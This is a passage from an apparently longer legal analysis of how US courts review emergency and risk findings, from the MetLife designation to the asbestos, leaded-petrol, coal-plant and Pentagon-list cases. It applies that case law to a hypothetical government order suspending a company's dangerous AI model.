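| Lender | Gross exposure | Collateral | Uncovered amount | Loss after 60% recovery | Loss compared with the lender's size |
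|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | $10 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.4% of its $100 billion capital |
| Small bank | $2 billion | None | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | 20% of its $4 billion capital |
| Money market fund | $1 billion | None | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | 1% of its $40 billion in assets |
| Total | $13 billion | $9 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | |

The total exposure is about eight times the total loss. It is also misleading about which bank is in danger, because the large bank has most of the exposure but would lose a very small share of its capital, while the small bank would lose a fifth.

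The example also supports the Council's position. The fund loses only 1%, but funds of this kind usually aim to keep each share worth exactly a dollar, and investors may rush to withdraw if the price falls below that. The large bank may also have to sell its $9 billion of collateral quickly. If it gets 20% less, it receives $7.2 billion and its loss rises from $0.4 billion to $1.12 billion. Other owners of the same assets also lose money as prices fall.

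The Council gave this second point as its reason for not deducting collateral, arguing that collateral reduces the danger from exposures only by increasing the danger from hurried sales. Collyer accepted that collateral might move the danger from one channel to the other. In her view, the Council should then have estimated the damage from the sales, and it had not.

The Council put the financial markets' exposure to MetLife at $183 billion, while MetLife put it at $90 billion. For the largest banks and insurers alone, the Council's figure was $52 billion and MetLife's was $13 billion. They disagreed mainly about whether to deduct collateral and likely recoveries. The government pointed out that the Council had considered MetLife's lower figures and found them large enough to justify designation. MetLife replied that even the $90 billion measured total exposure, not losses.

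MetLife also calculated that no global bank had more than $3.2 billion at stake after these deductions. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had recently agreed to mortgage settlements of $13 billion and $16.65 billion without falling into distress.

This part of Collyer's ruling is the most open to criticism. The government said the Council had compared particular firms' exposures with their capital and used a quantitative model to estimate the effects of asset sales. MetLife objected that the model had it selling assets in random order instead of starting with the easiest to sell, but even if this made the estimate flawed, the Council had still made one. Past recoveries were also a doubtful guide, since the largest US insurers to fail had held less than $15 billion in assets. The statute says "could", so the Council did not need to predict a crisis in detail.

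But the Council's answer to the $90 billion figure was still thin. The Council needed to explain why losses spread across so many firms would seriously harm some of them, or how smaller losses would lead to a panic. It could have described a few possible crises, with assumptions about prices and withdrawals, and estimated the losses in each. MetLife pointed out that the Federal Reserve already tests banks this way.

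### Refusing to consider cost

MetLife's third winning argument relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015 while MetLife's case was under way. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided to regulate and said cost was irrelevant to that decision. It estimated that the rules would cost $9.6 billion a year. The measurable benefits of reducing the hazardous pollutants were worth only $4 million to $6 million a year, although cuts in other pollutants would bring tens of billions more.

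The Court ruled five to four against the agency. Justice Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad word that normally includes cost, and that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good". He did not require the agency to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the agency had considered cost later, when it set the actual emission limits. The majority answered that the agency had not relied on that reason when it decided to regulate. In 2016 the agency considered cost and again found regulation appropriate.

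Collyer applied the ruling to MetLife as follows:

1. The statute tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related" factors that it deems "appropriate". After *Michigan*, the word "appropriate" takes in cost.
2. Cost must also be "risk-related". The Council's guidance treated a company's own vulnerability to distress as part of the risk, and MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it weaker.
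3. The Council had refused to consider cost at all, so nobody could tell whether designation would do more harm than good.
4. The Council could not leave cost for the Federal Reserve to consider later, because it had already made the decision to regulate.

The government replied that the ten listed factors all help to show whether the company's distress could harm the financial system, and that none concerns the effects of designation on the company. It read "risk-related" as limiting any additional factors to the same subject. It also argued that Congress had already decided that supervision was worth its cost for companies that met the test. Even if cost could count as a risk-related factor, the government said, the words "deems appropriate" let the Council choose whether to consider it.

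MetLife answered that the duty did not depend on that phrase, because *State Farm* requires every agency to consider the important aspects of a problem, and whether a safety measure might make a company less safe is plainly one of them. MetLife also said it was asking the Council to consider the consequences of designation, not to carry out a formal cost-benefit analysis.

The government has the better argument about the wording. In *Michigan*, the word "appropriate" described the decision to regulate, but in the MetLife statute it describes which extra factors the Council chooses to consider. MetLife's wider argument is more persuasive, but it supports a narrower duty. The Council would have to ask whether capital rules might push MetLife towards failure, but would not necessarily have to consider lower profits that posed no such risk.

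A different statute can rule out considering cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider cost when it set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A developer arguing that the government ignored costs should therefore first check the law behind the order for a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If the law mentions only danger, the government will cite *Whitman*, and the developer will have to rely on the general duty from *State Farm*.

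### An appeal without a ruling

The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and most of the academics who filed briefs supported it. *Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief*, by Metzger and other law professors (2016), argues that Collyer misread both *Michigan* and the Dodd-Frank Act, which contains the designation power. *Professors Amicus Brief Supporting Appellant*, by the economists Acharya, Engle and colleagues (2016), explains the economics of systemic risk. *Scholars of Insurance and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) defends the Council's treatment of state regulation. The former Federal Reserve chairmen Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker also supported the Council. In the trial court, fifteen law professors had argued in *MetLife v FSOC Amicus Brief of 15 Law Profs* (2015) that the designation easily met a highly deferential test.

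MetLife's supporters included the state insurance commissioners' national association, the Cato Institute and business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber and ICI Amicus Brief* (2016), filed with a trade association for investment funds, repeats the complaints about an unexplained change and ignored consequences. Some academics also appear to have sided with MetLife. *Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) has a neutral title, but it was filed on 22 August, a week after MetLife's own brief. Court rules give outside supporters a week to file after the party they support, and the Council's supporters had filed in June.

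The appeals judges heard the case in October 2016 but never ruled on it. President Trump took office in January 2017 and ordered a review of the designation process that April. In November the Treasury recommended that the Council assess a company's likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits, much as MetLife had demanded. The two sides then jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, which it did on 23 January 2018.

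The dismissal left MetLife free of its designation, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. They may follow it if they find it persuasive, as a federal judge in California did in 2019 when citing Collyer on cost in an immigration case. A lawyer should therefore cite *Fox*, *State Farm* and *Michigan* for the rules, and use the MetLife opinion to show how a judge applied them to a systemic-risk designation.

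Later rulings have also weakened some of the arguments the government made on appeal. It relied on *Chevron*, which *Loper Bright* has since overruled, for deference to the Council's reading of the statute. It also asked for deference to the Council's reading of its own guidance, but *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limited that deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The words "deems appropriate" still help the government, since they give the Council some discretion.

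### How the guidance has changed since

The Council has since reversed its position on likelihood and cost with each change of administration.

| Guidance | Likelihood of distress | Cost of designation | Harm that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Promised to assess vulnerability, but the Council later denied that this meant likelihood | The Council said the statute did not call for it | "Significant damage" to the economy |
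| 2019 | The Council would assess it | The Council would designate only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | The Council dropped the assessment | The Council dropped the cost-benefit analysis | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | The Council would assess it again | Same test as in 2019 | "Severe damage" to the economy |

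In its 2019 guidance, the Council cited Collyer's opinion and said it would first try to address risky activities across a whole industry, and would designate a single company only if that failed. MetLife had asked for this approach in 2014, but the Council had refused to consider it. In 2023, under President Biden, the Council returned to the government's earlier argument that the statute requires it to assume a company is in distress.

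The 2023 change would have answered MetLife's first argument but perhaps not its third. The Council openly replaced its guidance and gave reasons, as *Fox* requires, so a company could no longer accuse it of secretly abandoning a promise to assess vulnerability. But Collyer based her cost ruling mainly on the statute, which the Council cannot rewrite. The Council has not designated a company in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, so none has had occasion to test this point.

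On 11 December 2025, staff presented the Council with possible revisions to its guidance on designating nonbank financial firms, according to Reg Report's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 the Council proposed to replace the 2023 guidance and largely restore the 2019 version. The public had until 14 May to comment. Under the proposal, the Council would assess how likely a firm is to fall into distress, to determine whether the benefits of designating it were "speculative or substantial" (FindKnowDo, *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*). If distress is very unlikely, preventing it has a smaller expected benefit, which makes the costs of designation harder to justify.

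The Council would also consider for the first time whether obstacles to economic growth and economic security could themselves threaten financial stability, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Before designating a company, it would tell the company which risks it had found and generally allow 180 days to fix them. The U.S. Treasury calls this an "off-ramp". A company that fixed the risks in time would avoid both the designation and the lawsuit, but it might have to give up a profitable business.

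A proposal does not bind the Council. A company under review should find out which guidance is in force and ask the Council in writing which version it is using. If the Council adopts the 2026 text and later designates a company, the company's lawyers can check every step of the cost-benefit analysis against what the Council promised. Critics may see that as a reason to promise less, since a challenger could argue that the Council failed to keep any one of its commitments. But a company that knows how the Council will judge it can also reduce the risk before anyone needs to go to court.

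## How much evidence of danger courts require

The judge in the MetLife case wanted regulators to estimate losses, and they could have used the insurer's accounts to do so. When a government acts against a new chemical or an AI model, it may have no past disasters to count, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. Courts do not require officials to wait, but they do check whether the danger meets the statute's conditions and whether officials started from correct facts.

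### The asbestos standard

OSHA, the workplace-safety agency behind the vaccine rule, can issue an emergency standard against a "grave danger" without public consultation, but it must replace the standard with an ordinary rule within six months.

In November 1983 OSHA used this power to cut the limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2.0 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It said that six months at the lower limit would save at least 80 lives. An association of asbestos manufacturers sued, and three judges struck the standard down in the Fifth Circuit's *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984). OSHA had reached its figure as follows:

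1. It took eleven studies of about 53,000 workers and calculated how many extra cancer deaths occurred at different levels of exposure.
2. Asbestos cancers take many years to appear, so no study showed deaths under the 2.0 limit, which dated only from 1976. OSHA assumed that the risk depends on the total number of fibres a worker inhales, so that ten years at one level is as dangerous as five years at twice that level.
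3. It multiplied the death rate at each level by the number of people working at that level.
4. It subtracted the deaths it still expected at 0.5 fibres, which left 210 lives saved.
5. It removed the lives it could save just by enforcing the old limit, which left 80.

The judges found that OSHA had overcounted the workers who would benefit. It attributed 57 of the 80 lives saved to drywall construction, but its own figures showed that about 75% of drywall workers already breathed air with only 0.2 fibres, so the new limit would not help them. That left about 14 lives saved in drywall work and 23 elsewhere, or roughly 40 in total.

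The court treated the seriousness of a risk as a policy decision for OSHA and was prepared to accept that 80 deaths were a grave danger. It did not say that 40 deaths were too few, but OSHA had justified the standard with the number 80, and under *Chenery* the judges could not uphold it on a different number. OSHA might have won if it had based the standard on 40 deaths and explained why that was a grave danger.

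The judges also distrusted using lifetime studies to predict the effect of six months' exposure, which is one-ninetieth of the 45-year working life OSHA assumed. That objection seems too strong, because it would apply to almost any slow-acting poison. The judges had a better point in saying they would trust such an estimate more after outside scientists had criticized it. OSHA had first given the court only the seven peer reviews it relied on, and it produced the unfavourable ones after the judges asked.

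The court also found that OSHA had not shown the new limit was necessary. Most employers would have met it by giving workers respirators, which existing rules already required for the dustiest work. OSHA's lawyer said the agency could not enforce that requirement on building sites without measuring the air. The judges replied that fear of losing an enforcement case hardly justified using the agency's "most dramatic weapon". OSHA also had not calculated how many lives enforcement would save.

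The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that a danger known for years cannot be an emergency. It treated earlier inaction as evidence against an emergency but not as proof, because otherwise an agency that had once been slow could never act quickly. In 1986 OSHA used the ordinary procedure to set a limit of 0.2 fibres, stricter than the one the court had rejected.

### Leaded petrol and nuclear waste

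In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was poisonous in large doses, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and nobody could say exactly how much harm came from exhaust fumes. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency, but the full court upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

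Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means putting them at risk, so the agency could act before anyone proved harm. He also thought that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before an official may act. He would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when the statute was precautionary and the evidence was at the limits of science. The agency had several kinds of imperfect evidence that supported the same conclusion. The dissenters thought the agency had not shown that lead from exhaust, rather than from other sources, contributed enough to matter.

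The majority also gave substantial deference to the agency's reading of "will endanger", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). After *Loper Bright*, a government lawyer can no longer rely on that deference. But Wright's reading of "endanger" does not depend on it, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the clause to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

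In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a prediction of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards for nuclear plants to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, although no permanent burial site existed. The Court gave three reasons for upholding the assumption. It had a limited use, as one entry in a table of environmental effects. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and balanced it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the table, such as that certain radioactive gases would all escape before burial. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and Justice O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

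Courts can therefore also defer to an official who finds no emergency. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit accepted OSHA's finding that ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, posed no grave danger, partly because employers were voluntarily reducing exposure, but it ordered the agency to speed up its ordinary rule (Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* (1983)).

Taking public comments before deciding gave the petrol and nuclear agencies an advantage that OSHA lacked in the asbestos case. An official who certifies an AI emergency will probably also have skipped public comments, so a judge is likely to trust the official's estimates less.

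### Where deference to predictions ends

A judge can check how many drywall workers breathed a given amount of asbestos, but cannot check a prediction of how many will develop cancer decades later. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), an earlier asbestos case, the D.C. Circuit treated such predictions as close to policy choices. When the science cannot settle a question, an official has to choose between the risk of restricting people needlessly and the risk of letting them die, and Congress gave that choice to the official.

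In national-security cases, judges also defer because the government may know things it cannot publish. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its US market. The justices gave substantial respect to the government's judgement that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, and did not require proof that it would.

But a factual mistake does not become a prediction just because an official bases a forecast on it. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" and must explain why the evidence it has supports its choice.

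### The power-plant orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run in wartime or when the Secretary determines that "an emergency exists", for example because of an electricity shortage. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reports that the Energy Department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a storm or heat wave, and 61 in the following two years. By October 2026, the department had used these orders to stop seven plants from retiring.

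The first was J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan that its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close on 31 May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the closure. On 23 May the Secretary ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days, citing two documents. One was a summer assessment by NERC, the body that sets grid reliability standards. It warned of an "elevated risk" of shortfalls in MISO's region, but NERC had also written that the region had "adequate anticipated resources" for peak demand. The other was a presentation on MISO's capacity auction, in which MISO had secured enough power for the summer.

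When opponents asked the department to reconsider, it added that most regions would face "unacceptable reliability risks within five years". A July 2025 department study projected that the hours each year without enough electricity would rise from 8.1 to between 270 and 817 by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). However, the department cautioned in the study that these figures did not mean grid operators would let demand grow enough to cause such shortages.

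The department told the court that the statute "broadly defines" an emergency and leaves the response to its discretion (Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026)). It said the Secretary had applied his expertise to "the totality of this evidence" (Utility Dive). At the hearing, its lawyer stressed that closing a plant is permanent and that planned data centres would need power. Judge Cornelia Pillard doubted that the order had any basis without NERC's warning (Utility Dive).

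On 11 September 2026, Pillard and two colleagues on the D.C. Circuit vacated the order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. They held that an emergency is a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department in particular, because the Act leaves ordinary planning to the states. A "mere possibility" of a shortfall, with no specifics about its "severity, timing, location, or likelihood", was not enough, and a risk five years away was even less of an emergency.

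The judges accepted that an emergency can include harm that is not imminent. Their example was a deteriorating nuclear plant that will cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. The department may act if the state will not do so in time.

Formally, the court ruled on authority and did not reach the other challenges. But to apply their definition, the judges had to read the department's two documents closely. A company that objects to thin evidence should therefore also argue that the facts do not amount to an "emergency" under the statute. The ruling left President Trump's national energy emergency in place, as a lawyer for the challengers pointed out in Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency' to justify keeping*.

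The government has stronger evidence for its later orders. POWER reported that MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025, and MISO called on Campbell for large amounts of electricity during a June heat wave, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025). This shows that the grid was under strain, but not that there would have been a blackout without Campbell. It could not support the first order, because the Secretary did not have this evidence in May.

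Keeping the Campbell coal plant open had cost Consumers Energy $259 million by the end of June 2026, net of $239 million in revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). By November the company had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). It wants to recover the cost from customers in Michigan and ten other states.

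The department asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. States led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the ruling weakened the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused on 4 December (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government has until early March 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

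The plant is still open. The vacated order had expired more than a year before the ruling. In mid-November the department issued its seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027 and cites a report on the previous winter's cold weather. Challenges to four earlier extensions were pending when the court ruled, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), and several lawsuits over the other plants were awaiting the decision.

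### Should judges defer more in an emergency?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts should defer to the government in emergencies. They say that more security often requires giving up some liberty, and that in a crisis officials can weigh the two better than judges because officials have secret information and can act quickly. They doubt that panic makes officials systematically overreact, or that governments usually keep emergency powers after the danger has passed. On this view, judges who intervene may block good measures as often as bad ones.

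David Cole replies in *No Reason to Believe* (2008) that officials have political reasons to overreact, particularly when the burden falls on foreigners or minorities with little influence. He adds that secrecy hides their mistakes. Stephen Holmes objects on more practical grounds in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), arguing that rules can improve fast decisions. Hospital emergency staff, for example, follow fixed protocols because people make mistakes under pressure.

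The case for deference is strongest in the first days of a crisis and weakens as officials gain time to collect evidence. By the seventh Campbell order, the department had had almost 18 months to collect it. Cole's argument about powerless groups applies less well to a large AI company that can lobby Congress, but it could apply to a small developer or a foreign one.

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Jacob Gersen and Vermeule argue that courts should also defer to agencies in ordinary regulation. An agency with little time may have a good reason not to investigate further, and it still has to choose between two options when the evidence favors neither. They conclude that a judge should ask only whether the agency had reasons for what it did. They consider *Baltimore Gas* more typical than *State Farm*, and found that agencies had won about nine in ten of these challenges in the Supreme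 Court since 1983.

That record should give the government only limited reassurance, because the Supreme Court hears few such cases and its results are a poor guide to how a trial judge will treat a hurried finding. The government has also lost important cases since, including *Regents* in 2020 and *Ohio v. EPA* in 2024, when five justices suspended an air-pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

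The Secretary might lose the Larkfield case even under Gersen and Vermeule's approach, because the Secretary gave no reason for leaving the misuse filter out. A deferential judge could have accepted the explanation that testing the filter properly would take three weeks and that an attack might come sooner.

### Evidence for an AI emergency

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%.

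Disagreement of this kind does not prevent an official from acting. The asbestos judges accepted that an agency may choose between conflicting evidence of similar quality, and may use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. But they compared six months at one exposure limit with six months at another, rather than asking how dangerous asbestos is in general. Larkfield's judge would similarly want to know how much danger a 90-day suspension of this model would remove, and a forecast about all AI up to 2100 would not show this.

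Suppose the Secretary estimates a 2% chance that someone will use the unfiltered model to cause a regional blackout within the 90 days. If the filter would stop nine attacks in ten, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If half of the remaining attackers could do the same damage with a rival's model, the suspension lowers the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, a twentieth of the original estimate. An official could still decide that a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe justifies the order, and *Ethyl* supports giving weight to severity. But an official who cited the 2% estimate and ignored the filter would repeat OSHA's mistake.

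A judge will not examine every statement in such a finding equally closely.

| Statement in the finding | What kind of statement it is | How closely a judge is likely to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model shut down a simulated grid controller | Present fact | Closely, against the test report |
| The filter does not stop this | Present fact, if the testers tried it | Closely; the second report contradicts it |
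| A hostile group will probably try this within 90 days | Prediction | Lightly, if the official explains the basis for it |
| A small chance of a regional blackout justifies a suspension | Policy choice | Very lightly, if the statute leaves it to the official |

The invented law requires an "imminent danger", which is harder to show than a danger that "could" arise. The government's best answer may be to cite the D.C. Circuit's nuclear plant example. If Larkfield were about to publish its model's weights, no later order could recall them, so officials might have to act now to prevent harm that is months away. That argument is much weaker if Larkfield keeps the model on its own servers, because the company could switch it off when the danger became clearer.

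## Notice, secret evidence and the right to answer

A company can correct a mistaken test report only if it sees the report. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Before officials label a company a danger, due process usually requires them to show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Officials can postpone these steps in an emergency, and they may withhold classified evidence.

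### How the rule developed

In 1997 the State Department designated the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organization. Two years later it renewed the designation and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which it considered the same organization under another name. The designation froze any money the groups had in American banks, kept certain members out of the country and made it a crime to give either group material support. The statute did not require the department to warn the groups or show them any evidence.

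The D.C. Circuit held in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (Sentelle, 2001) that the government violated due process by designating groups as foreign terrorist organizations before hearing from them. The government argued that national security justified the delay. Judge Sentelle answered that national security can justify withholding classified documents, but does not explain why officials cannot send unclassified ones before they decide. He described a short letter that would tell a group about the planned designation, summarize the unclassified record and invite contrary evidence, and he could not see how sending it would damage foreign policy. The groups had a right to reply in writing, but not to anything like a trial.

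The groups won, but their designations stayed in force while the department considered their replies. The department re-entered the People's Mojahedin's designation in September 2001 and made a new one the next month, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld its decision. In 2008 the People's Mojahedin asked the department to revoke the designation, saying that it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to US forces in 2003. The department refused, and only then gave the group a heavily redacted 20-page summary of its reasons. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back again because the group, though it had submitted its own evidence, had not had a chance to answer the department's. The department removed the group from the list in 2012.

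In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (Henderson, 2014), the same court applied the rule to a business deal. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One site was inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for training, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Other foreign-owned turbines were operating nearby. The Committee, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered the company to sell the projects within 90 days. Ralls had sent the Committee a 25-page notice, answered its questions and given a presentation, but it said officials never told it what worried them.

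The government argued that Ralls had bought the projects knowing that the President might block the deal, and that it could have asked for approval first. Judge Henderson replied that Ralls owned the projects under state law from the day it bought them, and that the government cannot remove constitutional protection by announcing that it may take property later. Ralls could not tailor its submissions to concerns it did not know about. It was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, though not to an account of the President's private thinking. The two sides settled in 2015.

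*Ralls* is particularly useful to a company facing a law that bars ordinary review. The statute in that case barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still examine the procedure that led to it. A due-process claim would therefore be one of the few Larkfield could bring against an export control.

### What the company must have lost

A company has no right to notice unless the government has deprived it of property or liberty, and damage to its reputation is not enough. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave shopkeepers a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that this alone did not entitle him to a hearing. In an earlier case, a police chief posted a notice in liquor shops that named a woman as an excessive drinker and made it illegal to sell her alcohol. She was entitled to a hearing because she had lost a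 legal right as well as her reputation. Lawyers call the requirement to show both losses the "stigma-plus" test.

Two August 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies show how much a company's challenge depends on which loss it claims. Listed companies cannot get Pentagon contracts or certain support from other departments. The drone maker DJI argued that the label had largely shut it out of its business. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on 14 August in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), because DJI had lost some customers but by its own account was still the market leader. DJI had mentioned that it could not get Pentagon contracts but had not argued that this exclusion was itself a loss of liberty, so the court treated that argument as forfeited.

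Four days later, Hesai won with the argument DJI had left out. Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024. In October, while Hesai's lawsuit was pending, the Pentagon removed it and immediately relisted it for new reasons, again without showing it the evidence first. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court held that automatic exclusion from government contracts, together with the damage to Hesai's reputation, triggered the right to notice. Hesai did not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

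The government also argued that any error was harmless because Hesai had not shown what evidence it would have submitted or how that evidence could have changed the result. The judges answered that Hesai could not have tailored its evidence to material it had not seen, and they refused to presume that a reply would have made no difference. A company that received no notice therefore has less to prove than one complaining about a smaller mistake. It should still tell the court what it would have said, because other courts may require more proof. Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

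Larkfield has clearly lost property if the Secretary takes a copy of its weights, since the Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property. Its claim about the release is slightly weaker, because the government might say nobody has a right to sell a dangerous product. Larkfield could answer that it owns the model and the order stops it from using its property. But if the Secretary only published a statement calling the model dangerous, Larkfield would need to find a law that attached a consequence to that statement, such as a ban on federal contracts.

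### When officials may act first

The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act without a prior hearing when waiting would defeat the purpose of acting. In 1908 it let Chicago's inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal officials shut a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The mine's owner could get a prompt hearing after the shutdown, and the statute and its regulations specified what inspectors should look for.

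Courts also consider whether the owner could use the warning to frustrate the measure. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Company* (1974), the Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because someone might otherwise have moved, hidden or destroyed it. But in 1993 it required notice before the government seized a house in a drug case, because the owner could not move the house.

National security alone does not justify postponing notice. The 2001 ruling requires a "showing of particularized need", meaning a reason why warning the specific organization would do harm. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit accepted such a reason for the State Department's quick closure of the Palestine Information Office in Washington over alleged terrorist activities. In Hesai's case, the government said that companies with advance notice might create new entities or hide their ownership. Judge Garcia was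 not persuaded, because Hesai's shares traded publicly and the company already knew of the Pentagon's interest. The government had not explained why another warning would give Hesai any new reason to hide information.

Model weights are more like the yacht than the house, because an employee can copy them abroad within hours. If officials had evidence that Larkfield planned to publish its weights, they would have good reason to forbid publication without first hearing from Larkfield. They would find it harder to justify demanding a copy immediately, because an order to keep the weights where they are would prevent publication for the week or two that Larkfield needs to reply, and a court may be unable to reverse a handover. The government's best justification for an immediate handover would be evidence that thieves were already inside Larkfield's network.

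### Evidence that only the judge sees

The government can often show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company or its lawyers, and the judge does not reveal its contents in the published opinion. Congress expressly allowed this for terrorist designations and, from December 2024, for the Pentagon's list. Secret evidence can occasionally help the challenger. In the 2001 case, the government denied that the National Council had substantial connections with the United States, but the judges read the whole record, including the classified part, and found that it did.

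In DJI's case, the trial judge ruled without reading the secret evidence. The Pentagon had concluded that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but DJI received a version of the report with every word of that section blacked out except the heading. The trial judge upheld the conclusion using arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. The appeals court held that this broke the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact justifications. Judge Garcia pointed out that the hidden reason might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers cited. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it.

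DJI also lost on the finding that it was receiving help from the Chinese state. The Pentagon relied on an article about benefits for government-recognized technology centres, which described DJI as one of 1,636. DJI's lawyers wrote in their brief that the company had never received such help as a result of being recognized, but the court gave their statement no weight because it was unsupported. A company should give the agency a sworn statement and supporting accounts before the agency decides.

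WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, is an example of what can go wrong when officials do not let a company check their evidence. WuXi met Pentagon officials in August 2024 and again in November 2025. It did not know at the second meeting that the deputy secretary had told Congress in October that the company belonged on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon listed WuXi in June 2026 and gave its public reasons in one sentence, saying that the company had ownership or affiliation links to two Chinese state bodies and the army. WuXi saw parts of the Pentagon's internal report only after it sued.

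The Pentagon had written in that report that a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi, but its sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that a stake of the size the Pentagon described would have been worth about $850 million, while the fund's real holding was worth about $200,000. The Pentagon also described WuXi as a partner of Chinese universities in drug studies, but the document it cited listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The University of Michigan had a closer link than WuXi, since a separate entry named it as the applicant for another study, at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities.

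On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of WuXi in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). He called review in national-security cases "extremely deferential" but would not defer to a misreading of the evidence. He did not decide WuXi's due-process claim, and he left the Pentagon free to list the company again if its reasons were accurate.

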